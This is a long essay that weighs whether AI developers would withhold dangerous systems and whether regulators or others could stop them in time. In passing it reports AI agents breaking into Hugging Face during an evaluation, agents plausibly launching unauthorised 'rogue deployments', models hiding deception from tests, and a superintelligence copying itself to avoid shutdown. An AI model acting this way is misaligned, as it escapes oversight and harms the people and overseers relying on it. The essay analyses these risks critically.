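# Would AI developers hold back a dangerous system, and could others stop one in time?

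## The objection and what it has to show

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that build AI systems at or near the most capable level. Many AI researchers have warned that one of their systems could someday cause a catastrophe. A common objection is that such a system might be possible but would never get the chance to do harm. On this view, developers would not release a dangerous system because they employ capable people, they would suffer from a disaster along with everyone else, and a product that injures its users tends to ruin the firm that sells it. If one developer tried anyway, the objection goes, it would be stopped by a government, a court, a rival, a chip supplier or an employee who speaks out.

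The two claims make a stronger objection together than either would alone. A careless developer can do only limited damage if outsiders reliably step in, and a slow response from outsiders matters less if developers are reliably careful. A critic therefore has to show that developers and outsiders can both fail on the same occasion.

The objection comes up often enough that people who worry about AI have written answers to it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio responds to the belief that corporations will design only well-behaved AI and that existing laws are enough. He argues that safety and profit can conflict, and that when the risks are this uncertain, developers easily convince themselves that they will find a solution. The essay *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human) lists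 the claim about outsiders among its counterarguments: the danger will become obvious and widely accepted years before it arrives, and people will then stop. These are two predictions, and the second could fail even if the first came true.

In another version of the objection, firms reckless enough to go ahead would be too inept to build anything dangerous. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers that even the less reckless companies cut corners and alter voluntary commitments they find they can't meet. Among academic philosophers, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) analyse objections of this general kind in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) sort the ways humanity might survive powerful AI in *AI Survival Stories*. One of those ways is a ban on AI research,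 through which outsiders would stop all developers at once.

### What counts as dangerous

"Dangerous" covers two kinds of harm here. In misuse, a person wants to do damage and the system helps, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon; the system works exactly as its user asks. In loss of control, the system pursues something its developers did not intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps separate variables for the two because they have different causes and call for different interventions. In its schematic model, the risk of misuse depends on how capable the system is, what it can reach, how harmful the user's purpose is and how weak the safeguards are. The risk from a misaligned system depends on capability, reach and safeguards as well, and also on how far the system acts by itself, how long it can keep operating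 and how well it plans. (The model has no calibrated numbers in it and yields no probabilities.)

A developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself prevents most misuse by outsiders, who would have to steal the model to use it. But the developer could still lose control of the model, even if no customer ever uses it.

Danger also comes in degrees. A developer could sincerely promise never to release a dangerous system and still release one that it thinks has a 1% chance of causing disaster. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this to a taxi driver offering to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström adds that nobody has reliable probabilities for a new AI model, that the developer has not asked the people it would put at risk, and that the developer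 should have to show before deployment that the risk is small. The objection needs something close to this standard. If "dangerous" means only "known to be catastrophic", the claim that developers would hold back is nearly a truism and doesn't cover models whose danger is in doubt.

### Where a model can do harm

Release means making a model available outside the organisation that built it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several ways of doing this, including gradual release, access for selected users and access through a hosted service. Two stages come before release.

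Training a model produces its weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, argues that the risk begins during training and testing. Thieves may take the weights, and a system may misbehave while its developer is still training it. Testing is also risky. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's investigation the following month. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that AI systems already violate rules meant to constrain them.

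METR regards training as the hardest internal stage to reverse. A developer can halt a training run, but the weights remain and someone can still steal them. Deleting the weights would work only if no copy had got out, and it would destroy a very expensive asset.

Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff start using the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how much this can differ from what customers see. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model write experimental code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. The model may also help to build its successor, so a fault in it can spread to later systems.

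METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information on how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it highly robust against security measures, though METR expected that to change substantially within months. The conclusion is tentative and concerns only what agents could have started, but the danger it describes does not depend on a model being released.

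A developer can end internal use by switching the model off. This stops further harm from the copies the developer controls, but it does not retrieve a copy that has already left the developer's systems or repair code the model has sabotaged.

With limited access, only chosen customers or testers can use the model, and the developer knows who they are and can revoke their accounts. With public hosted access, nearly anyone can send requests to the model, which still runs on computers the developer controls, usually behind filters and with training to refuse harmful requests. The developer can withdraw this access too, and METR accepts that taking a model off its public interface would end misuse by third parties. But users keep what they have already obtained, such as a working piece of malicious code. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the other side of the regulatory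 debate, points out that the full original model is far more powerful than any "ensured safe" service built on top of it. This holds for all hosted services, since the filters restrict only the customers and the company keeps the full model.

Publishing a model's weights is the stage a developer can't undo. Anyone can then download the weights, run them without filters and retrain them. The developer can take down its own page, but every existing copy keeps working.

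A promise about release, even one that every developer keeps, covers limited access, hosted access and open weights, but not training, testing or internal deployment. A defender of the objection can fairly reply that internal users are a modest number of vetted employees, and that internal use is how a developer finds out that a model is dangerous in the first place. That seems right for misuse by strangers, but it helps much less with theft or loss of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, so a model that a company withholds from the public as too dangerous may still be in use inside the company. To cover these stages, the objection needs the broader claim that developers would not train, use or release a dangerous system without adequate safeguards.

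### What it takes to stop a project from outside

An outsider who is to stop a project needs four things.

Notice means knowing that the project exists and is dangerous. Released models generate plenty of it, through what Kwon and Casper list as user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal deployment produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise finds that policymakers and the public are ill-equipped to measure or govern these risks because they lack visibility. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists incident reporting and sharing among the most evident gaps in countries' responses to AI risks.

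Authority is the legal or contractual right to intervene. A regulator may know of a danger but have no authority to act on it. For example, Kwon and Casper read the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, as enforceable only once a developer releases a system externally.

Means are the practical ability to make a stop work, such as cutting off computing power or getting engineers to obey an order. Nobody has the means to stop a model with open weights. People might also lose the means to stop a sufficiently capable system, even while it is in one data centre. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence, which would have strong reasons to prevent this and could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. They argue that the only chance to stop a system comes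 before it reaches that level.

That leaves time. Write $T_{\text{detect}}$ for the detection lag (the delay between a harmful event and the moment someone able to act learns of it), $T_{\text{decide}}$ for the time it takes to choose a response, $T_{\text{act}}$ for the time it takes to carry it out, and $T_{\text{irrev}}$ for the time from that first event until the harm is past undoing. The stop succeeds only if

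$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{irrev}}.$$

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a related comparison between the time separating deployments of consequential new capabilities and the time an adequate response takes. It warns against reading too much into a response that takes longer, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may delay deployment until better controls are ready. A slow response from outsiders is a problem mainly when nothing else is restraining the system.

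All four have to be present together, which makes a stop harder than it sounds. If each were in place 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be in place together only about 66% of the time. For a stop to succeed 80% of the time, each would have to be in place about 95% of the time.

### What two safeguards are worth

A small calculation shows what the objection is worth under given assumptions. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Call it an occasion whenever a developer has a dangerous model and must decide whether to go ahead. Suppose the developer goes ahead one time in ten, and that outsiders then fail to stop it one time in five. The chance that the model gets past both safeguards is

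$$0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02,$$

or 2%. That looks reassuring, and for a single occasion perhaps it is. Over 20 independent occasions the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

Häggström makes the same point about people who would accept a 2% chance of human extinction in return for the benefits of AI. If that allowance applies to each new model separately, extinction becomes more likely than survival after a few dozen releases (35, at exactly 2% each). His 2% is the chance of extinction, whereas the 2% above is the chance that a dangerous model gets through, which might do much less harm.

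*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that a very strong safety case, meaning a structured and auditable argument that a system is safe enough, might have to show that existential risk stays below 0.25% over a company's whole lifetime. Spread over 20 occasions, that allows about 0.0125% each. If the developer still goes ahead one time in ten, and if every model that gets through leads to catastrophe (a harsh assumption), outsiders could fail only about once in 800 attempts, far less often than one in five.

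Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 also takes for granted that the two safeguards fail independently, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Secrecy is one. A developer that works in secret hears fewer objections and so may be likelier to go ahead, while outsiders lose the notice on which everything else depends. Rendall and colleagues expect a race between rivals to encourage exactly this kind of secrecy. Suppose that half of all occasions arise in open projects and half in secret ones, with these rates:

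| Type of project | Developer goes ahead | Outsiders fail to stop it | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Secret | 18% | 35% | 6.3% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 3.2% |

The two safeguards still have average failure rates of 10% and 20%, but the risk that both fail on the same occasion has risen from 2% to 3.2%. Over 20 independent occasions, the risk that this happens at least once has risen from about 33% to about 48%. In the extreme case where outsiders miss every project that a developer decides to push through, the risk is 10% per occasion and about 88% over 20.

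Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a starker version for technical safety methods. If ten methods each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail once in ten billion times. If the same conditions defeat all ten, the combined failure rate is still one in ten. The same reasoning applies to the objection's long list of possible outsiders. If a regulator, a court and a rival all fail to hear about a project, the three together are no more likely to stop it than one of them alone.

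Dependence between *occasions* instead lowers the chance of at least one failure. Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to stop every dangerous model or to let 4% of them through. The average failure rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one failure in 20 occasions drops from 33% to about 28%, because the failures are concentrated in the bad case.

The one-in-five figure needs the most care. It has to be the rate at which outsiders fail to stop developers who have already decided to go ahead and who may be hiding that decision. The failure rate across all projects would be the wrong figure to use, because it includes projects whose developers cooperate and so could be much lower.

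## The case that developers would be careful enough

The calculation above gave developers a one-in-ten chance of going ahead with a dangerous model. People who make the objection think the chance is much lower, and close to zero for anything that could kill large numbers of people. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made this argument at a press event in Paris when he was Meta's chief AI scientist: "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). In a Twitter exchange quoted in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he wrote that at worst nobody will find a good way to make such systems safe, and then nobody will deploy them. LeCun now chairs AMI Labs and hasn't changed his mind. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls warnings of extinction wrong and "extremely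 destructive".

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that AI disaster stories depend on people who are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. He accepts that one can always imagine a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer, but his advice is not to build one.

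This confidence rests on several different arguments, and some hold up better than others.

### Developers would suffer too

The simplest argument is that AI developers would take care because they would lose as much as anyone if humanity died out. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then a PhD student at Berkeley, made this argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). *Why AI risk might be solved* gives his shorter version, "nobody wants to build unaligned AI", meaning AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) lists Shah, Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and two others as researchers who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would turn out safe.

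Shah guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future. He called the figure extremely rough. Even this optimistic estimate leaves about a 10% chance of extinction from this cause alone.

The trouble with the argument is that a developer's own loss is smaller than everyone's loss put together. Suppose a developer gains $B$ if a system works and loses $L$ if it ends in disaster, and let $p$ be the chance of disaster. A developer that considers only its own interests goes ahead whenever $(1-p)B > pL$, which is the same as

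$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would gain $10 billion from success and lose its entire value of $100 billion in a disaster, while society as a whole would gain $50 billion or lose $10 trillion. The company would go ahead at any risk below about 9%, but society should refuse any risk above about 0.5%. At a risk of 3%, even a well-informed, rational company would go ahead, and everyone else would want it to stop.

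The gap remains even when the disaster is extinction. An executive might accept a 1% risk of dying in return for enormous wealth or a place in history, and some mountaineers accept higher risks. But the same decision would impose that 1% risk on about 8 billion other people, an average of 80 million deaths. As Shah says, extinction is as bad for the executive as for any other individual, but an executive who considers only their own life will take risks that everyone else would reject.

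Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that they might be building something catastrophic. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* collects their statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI described the bad case in January 2023 as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2017 that the situation was "terrifying in all directions", but that not building AI wasn't an option because he doubted civilisation would survive without it. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%. These people already know that they would die too. They went ahead because they expected great benefits, or because they thought someone else would build it anyway, in which case holding back would do little for their own safety.

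Developers would presumably stop at some level of danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Self-interest probably keeps a developer from launching a system it expects to kill everyone, but it gives much less protection when the developer thinks the risk is a few per cent.

### An unsafe product is a bad product

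The next argument doesn't depend on anyone at the company fearing for their life. Customers avoid products that hurt them, courts award damages and regulators withdraw licences, so a company that wants to make money has to make things that work safely. Pinker applies this to a thought experiment in which an AI whose sole goal is making paperclips turns the whole world, people included, into paperclips. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), he replies that no one would build such a machine because engineers never design a complex technology to pursue one goal at any cost, and adds, "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard." In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he borrows the AI researcher Stuart Russell's comparison with civil engineers, who don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down because that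 is what building a bridge means.

Pinker can point to death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents, which have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the most detailed example from AI itself, a comparison of four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise moved more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla had also been aggressive and was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped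 cause success here.

That is plausible, though four companies are a small sample and it was still unclear how Tesla would fare when they wrote. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that Tesla now runs robotaxis in Austin and other parts of Texas, and that even Waymo has had to recall the software on all its vehicles and suspend highway driving. Only Waymo publishes data detailed enough for a fair comparison with human drivers, so customers can't easily choose the safer car.

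The example also depends on features of driving that other uses of AI may lack. When a self-driving car hits someone, everybody can see whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm the recommendation algorithms do and who is to blame. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations. Market forces did not correct the problem, and regulators were slow. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

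They also acknowledge that races to the bottom on safety have been "extremely common". In garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation, companies could push the cost of accidents onto workers and customers, who had no good way to judge how safe anything was. They say these races end when regulation forces companies to bear those costs. Even Waymo and its rivals worked under the constant threat of losing a licence. If developers are careful largely because regulators are watching, a project hidden from regulators escapes both safeguards that the objection relies on.

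Pinker's accident statistics and LeCun's favourite comparison, with jet travel, both concern accidents that people could recover from. In TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun compares fears of superintelligence to a fear that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and send it off untested. He says they obviously wouldn't have, and that airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added a note saying that this process of trial and error killed thousands of passengers. LeCun had acknowledged such failures in a 2019 debate with Russell and Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, and that AI would bring mistakes too, though he doubted that anyone would build an existential threat by accident. The aviation industry could learn from its crashes because it and nearly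 everyone else survived each one. A company can improve a chatbot in the same way, but nobody could learn this way from an accident that people cannot recover from.

Lawsuits are supposed to make a company think ahead, before any accident. But a court can take from a company only what the company has. If a system has probability $p$ of causing harm $H$ and its developer has assets $A$, the developer's expected liability is at most

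$$p \times \min(H, A).$$

If the company worth 100 billion dollars has a 1% chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of harm, society's expected loss is 100 billion, while the company's is 1 billion. A safety measure that eliminated the risk for 5 billion would be well worth the money to society, but a company that looked only at its legal exposure wouldn't pay for it. Insurance doesn't solve this problem if no insurer could pay for the disaster either.

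Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes that, because nobody can collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, the law should make developers pay for creating uninsurable risks. Courts would order the payment when a system causes a smaller harm of a related kind. That would give developers a stronger reason to be careful, but it works only if a smaller harm comes first and someone recognises it as a near miss.

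Another difficulty is that the technology has so many uses. Narayanan and Kapoor want each sector to regulate its own uses of AI, as transport regulators do with cars. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian parliamentarians that liability by sector is a poor fit for general-purpose systems. A model that can help discover drugs, he said, could also help someone develop dangerous compounds or break into computers (openparliament.ca).

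Amodei, who runs one of the companies this argument is meant to cover, doesn't think it is sufficient. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes him disagreeing with people who think liability alone can ensure safety. Amodei adds that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." The market argument is weakest for a model that its developer uses only internally, because such a model has no customers to lose.

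### Problems appear in weaker systems first

Shah gave the most weight to a different argument, that if AI improves gradually, systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in catastrophic ones. He thought researchers would notice these failures and fix the cause instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again. He gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example therefore supports his claim about research, but it is little evidence of whether companies would stop when the harm was too great to tolerate.

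Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations don't hand important decisions to untried systems. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. A smarter system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers already test for. They expect defenders to have advantages, because developers can examine a model's internals and better AI will make deception easier to detect as well as easier to carry out.

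LeCun proposes hard-wiring a system's objectives so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. In the TIME interview, he grants that someone would still have to design the guardrails, but he thinks this is less difficult than people claim because it resembles writing laws for people. In the same answer, he says that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. For now, his solution is a research proposal that a developer can't rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

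Asya Bergal, one of Shah's interviewers, raised the main difficulty. Developers might fail to recognise what had gone wrong and then deploy a bigger version with the same fault, better hidden. For example, a developer might catch a model withholding information and train it until the behaviour no longer shows up in tests. The developer couldn't tell from those tests whether the training had removed the tendency or the model now withheld information only where nobody was checking.

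How much a clean test should reassure the developer depends on how often a hidden fault would pass. Suppose a properly repaired model always passes, and the developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the fault is merely hidden. If a hidden fault would pass 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8} \approx 0.19,$$

or 19%. If a hidden fault would pass only 10% of the time, the same result brings the suspicion down to about 2%. Running more tests of the first kind barely helps if the fault evades them all for the same reason.

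Shah replied to Bergal that it would be strange if nobody saw a system deliberately hiding information before the stakes became high, and that people would investigate once they saw it. He admitted that he had no particular argument for why the failure she described couldn't happen. This gap matters because he also believed that if AI did cause extinction, deception would almost certainly be involved. His optimism therefore depends on developers finding deception and actually fixing it, even though it is the kind of fault whose repair is hardest to confirm.

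Events since 2019 have supported the first half of his prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a serious failure, though far from catastrophic. Companies have paused some work in response to these warnings, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether their fixes address the causes.

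Ordinary testing also misses faults for mundane reasons, and *AI as Normal Technology* gives examples. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the validation data contained a strong clue to the answer. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot evidently didn't expect long conversations, in which it behaved very strangely. Narayanan and Kapoor use these cases to explain why hospitals and similar institutions adopt complex AI slowly, but in both cases a product also reached users with faults that seem obvious in hindsight.

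Slow adoption doesn't protect against people who want to do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later defence of the "normal technology" position, grants that an attacker needn't wait for an organisation to adopt anything. It proposes making society more resilient to attacks, which may be wise but isn't an argument that developers would be careful. The essay replies to a critic, Thompson, who argues that AI carries risks unknown even to its developers.

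Gradual correction also needs time between one model and the next. One commenter on the LeCun exchange thought the real disagreement was over how much warning people would get and how reliably companies like Meta would stop. Shah thought a slow takeoff, in which abilities grow step by step, was much more likely than a fast one. Amodei now sees AI "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", with everything happening faster. He wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. If he is right that this needs a law, developers can't count on having enough time to learn from each mistake.

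### Responsible companies pull the others up

Amodei also argues that a company that takes safety seriously can put pressure on its competitors to do the same, which he calls the Race to the Top. It can do this by publishing its techniques for others to adopt, attracting the best staff and giving the public detailed analyses of the risks. He stresses that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

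Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one of these candidates accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens quietly.

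The mechanism makes sense, since frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he gives no counts and doesn't say what X was. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates may mention X to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about X.

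A commitment on embedded evaluators is easier to check. These are outside testers who work within a company and have access like an employee's. Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and OpenAI followed, as Amodei's theory predicts. Zvi calls it an excellent commitment but thinks it has not entirely held up in practice. The companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A rival can copy a promise faster than it can do the work needed to keep it, and recruits will mostly hear about the promise.

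Even if other developers copied Anthropic perfectly, they would only reach its standard, which Zvi considers "woefully inadequate". If Anyone Builds It argues that Anthropic benefits from observers "grading on a curve", crediting it for being better than its competitors when they should ask whether it is safe enough. On either view, every developer could match Anthropic and still go ahead with a dangerous system.

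Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback. A company has more influence when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies accepting this, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the Race to the Top still works to some extent when a company is in second place. Settling the disagreement would require comparing how much Anthropic's example has improved safety with how much time has been lost because its competition sped up the field, and nobody has measured either.

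The pressure also works only on developers that care about the same recruits, customers and press coverage. A secret state project could ignore all three. Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real", and most of his essay is about legislation, which would bind companies whether or not another developer's example had influenced them.

### Are reckless developers too incompetent to be dangerous?

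Some developers won't follow anyone's example, but one argument is that firms this reckless would also be inept. Pinker comes close to this argument when he questions whether designers could be both gifted and idiotic. If it were right, it would greatly strengthen the objection, because the worst developers would drop out before they reached the frontier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply on the book's website that cutting corners often makes a company more competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in a flight control system on the 737 MAX and downplayed them, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were, and still are, giants in highly competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares think both were under pressure to get high-performance products to market sooner and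 more cheaply than their rivals. For an example from AI, they cite a July 2025 news story that Elon Musk's company xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense while a version of its chatbot was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

Being good at building a product and being careful about the harm it does are separate abilities, and a company can have the first without the second. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, needed considerable skill to fool the regulators. A critic could fairly say that these cases were hand-picked and that Uber and Cruise point the other way. But Uber and Cruise lost their place in the market because they were careless, and that doesn't show they lacked the skill to build a car that could hurt someone.

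Yudkowsky and Soares also hold the much stronger view that no team using anything like modern methods, however careful, could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. But their reply about corner-cutting assumes only that some reckless companies can stay competitive long enough to build something dangerous. Volkswagen, for comparison, kept up its cheating for about seven years.

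## The case that others would step in

Outsiders eventually caught Volkswagen. University researchers measured its diesel cars' emissions on the road, American regulators pressed the company about the results, and in 2015 it admitted cheating on emissions tests. A defender of the objection can argue that an AI company would find it harder to get away with something similar, because far more people are watching and a frontier developer depends on others for chips, electricity, customers and legal permission to operate. Whoever controls one of these might be able to stop a dangerous project even if the developer refused to cooperate.

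### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has the clearest legal power to take a frontier model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for the most advanced models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes increasingly forceful steps. The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, can demand documents from a developer and then run its own tests on the model, with access to source code if it needs it. As a final step, the Commission can ask a provider to limit a model's availability in the EU, take it off the market or recall it, according to *Article 93*, a page of the Commission's official guide to the Act.

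The European Commission can enforce this with fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. According to the Commission, developers must also tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the risks.

But the Commission's power extends only to the European market. It can keep a model from customers there while a company in California continues to train it and use it internally. Recalling an open-weight model would not disable copies that people had already downloaded.

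Lawyers also dispute how far the Act covers a model that is still in testing (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that Article 55 also obliges providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development. If the official's reading is right, the Commission can act on a model in testing only after it has escaped, which may be too late if the danger is loss of control.

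The Commission has moved slowly so far. It prefers to start with technical discussions and reserves its formal powers for when those aren't enough. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. It sent more questions in early November, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that information requests always come first. KultureGeek dates the companies' replies to 24 November and, citing Bloomberg, says formal investigations could begin in December or January.

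The Commission might move much more quickly in an emergency than in an inquiry into a past incident, which doesn't have to be fast, but it would still need enough people to judge the danger. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as smaller still. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

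### What American governments can order

The United States has more direct control over most frontier developers because they are based there, but Congress has not passed a law letting the government approve or forbid new models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this arrangement does not authorise mandatory licensing. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish its framework for the reviews so that Congress could use it to write its own rules.

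The president and the Commerce Department also have older powers that Congress created for other purposes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a licence to send a controlled item abroad. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule that treated the weights of some very large closed models as controlled items, though the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. American export law also generally counts showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. An order that covered such sharing could disrupt a developer's internal work as well as its foreign sales, since many AI researchers are foreign citizens.

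The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the transactions must involve some foreign interest. It would apply much more readily to a Chinese company's attempt to buy computing power than to an American company's training run in Texas. The Defense Production Act gives presidents some control over how industry supplies national defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

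A defender of the objection can argue that officials facing a real emergency will find some legal basis to act and leave the courts to settle the dispute afterwards. Anthropic's suspension of its model Claude Fable 5 on a government order in June 2026 gives this argument some support. But a power that officials have to improvise is less reliable than one that applies under known conditions, and it depends heavily on who is president.

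Governments can also work against caution by punishing developers that hold back. An analysis from Fudan University describes how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after the company refused contract terms allowing any lawful use of its models. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court halted the designation.

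The best-known state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The act lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a violation but gives them no power to halt a project. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

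Lawmakers in both states had tried to go further. A California bill would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The New York legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban before the law became final.

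### The White House Accord

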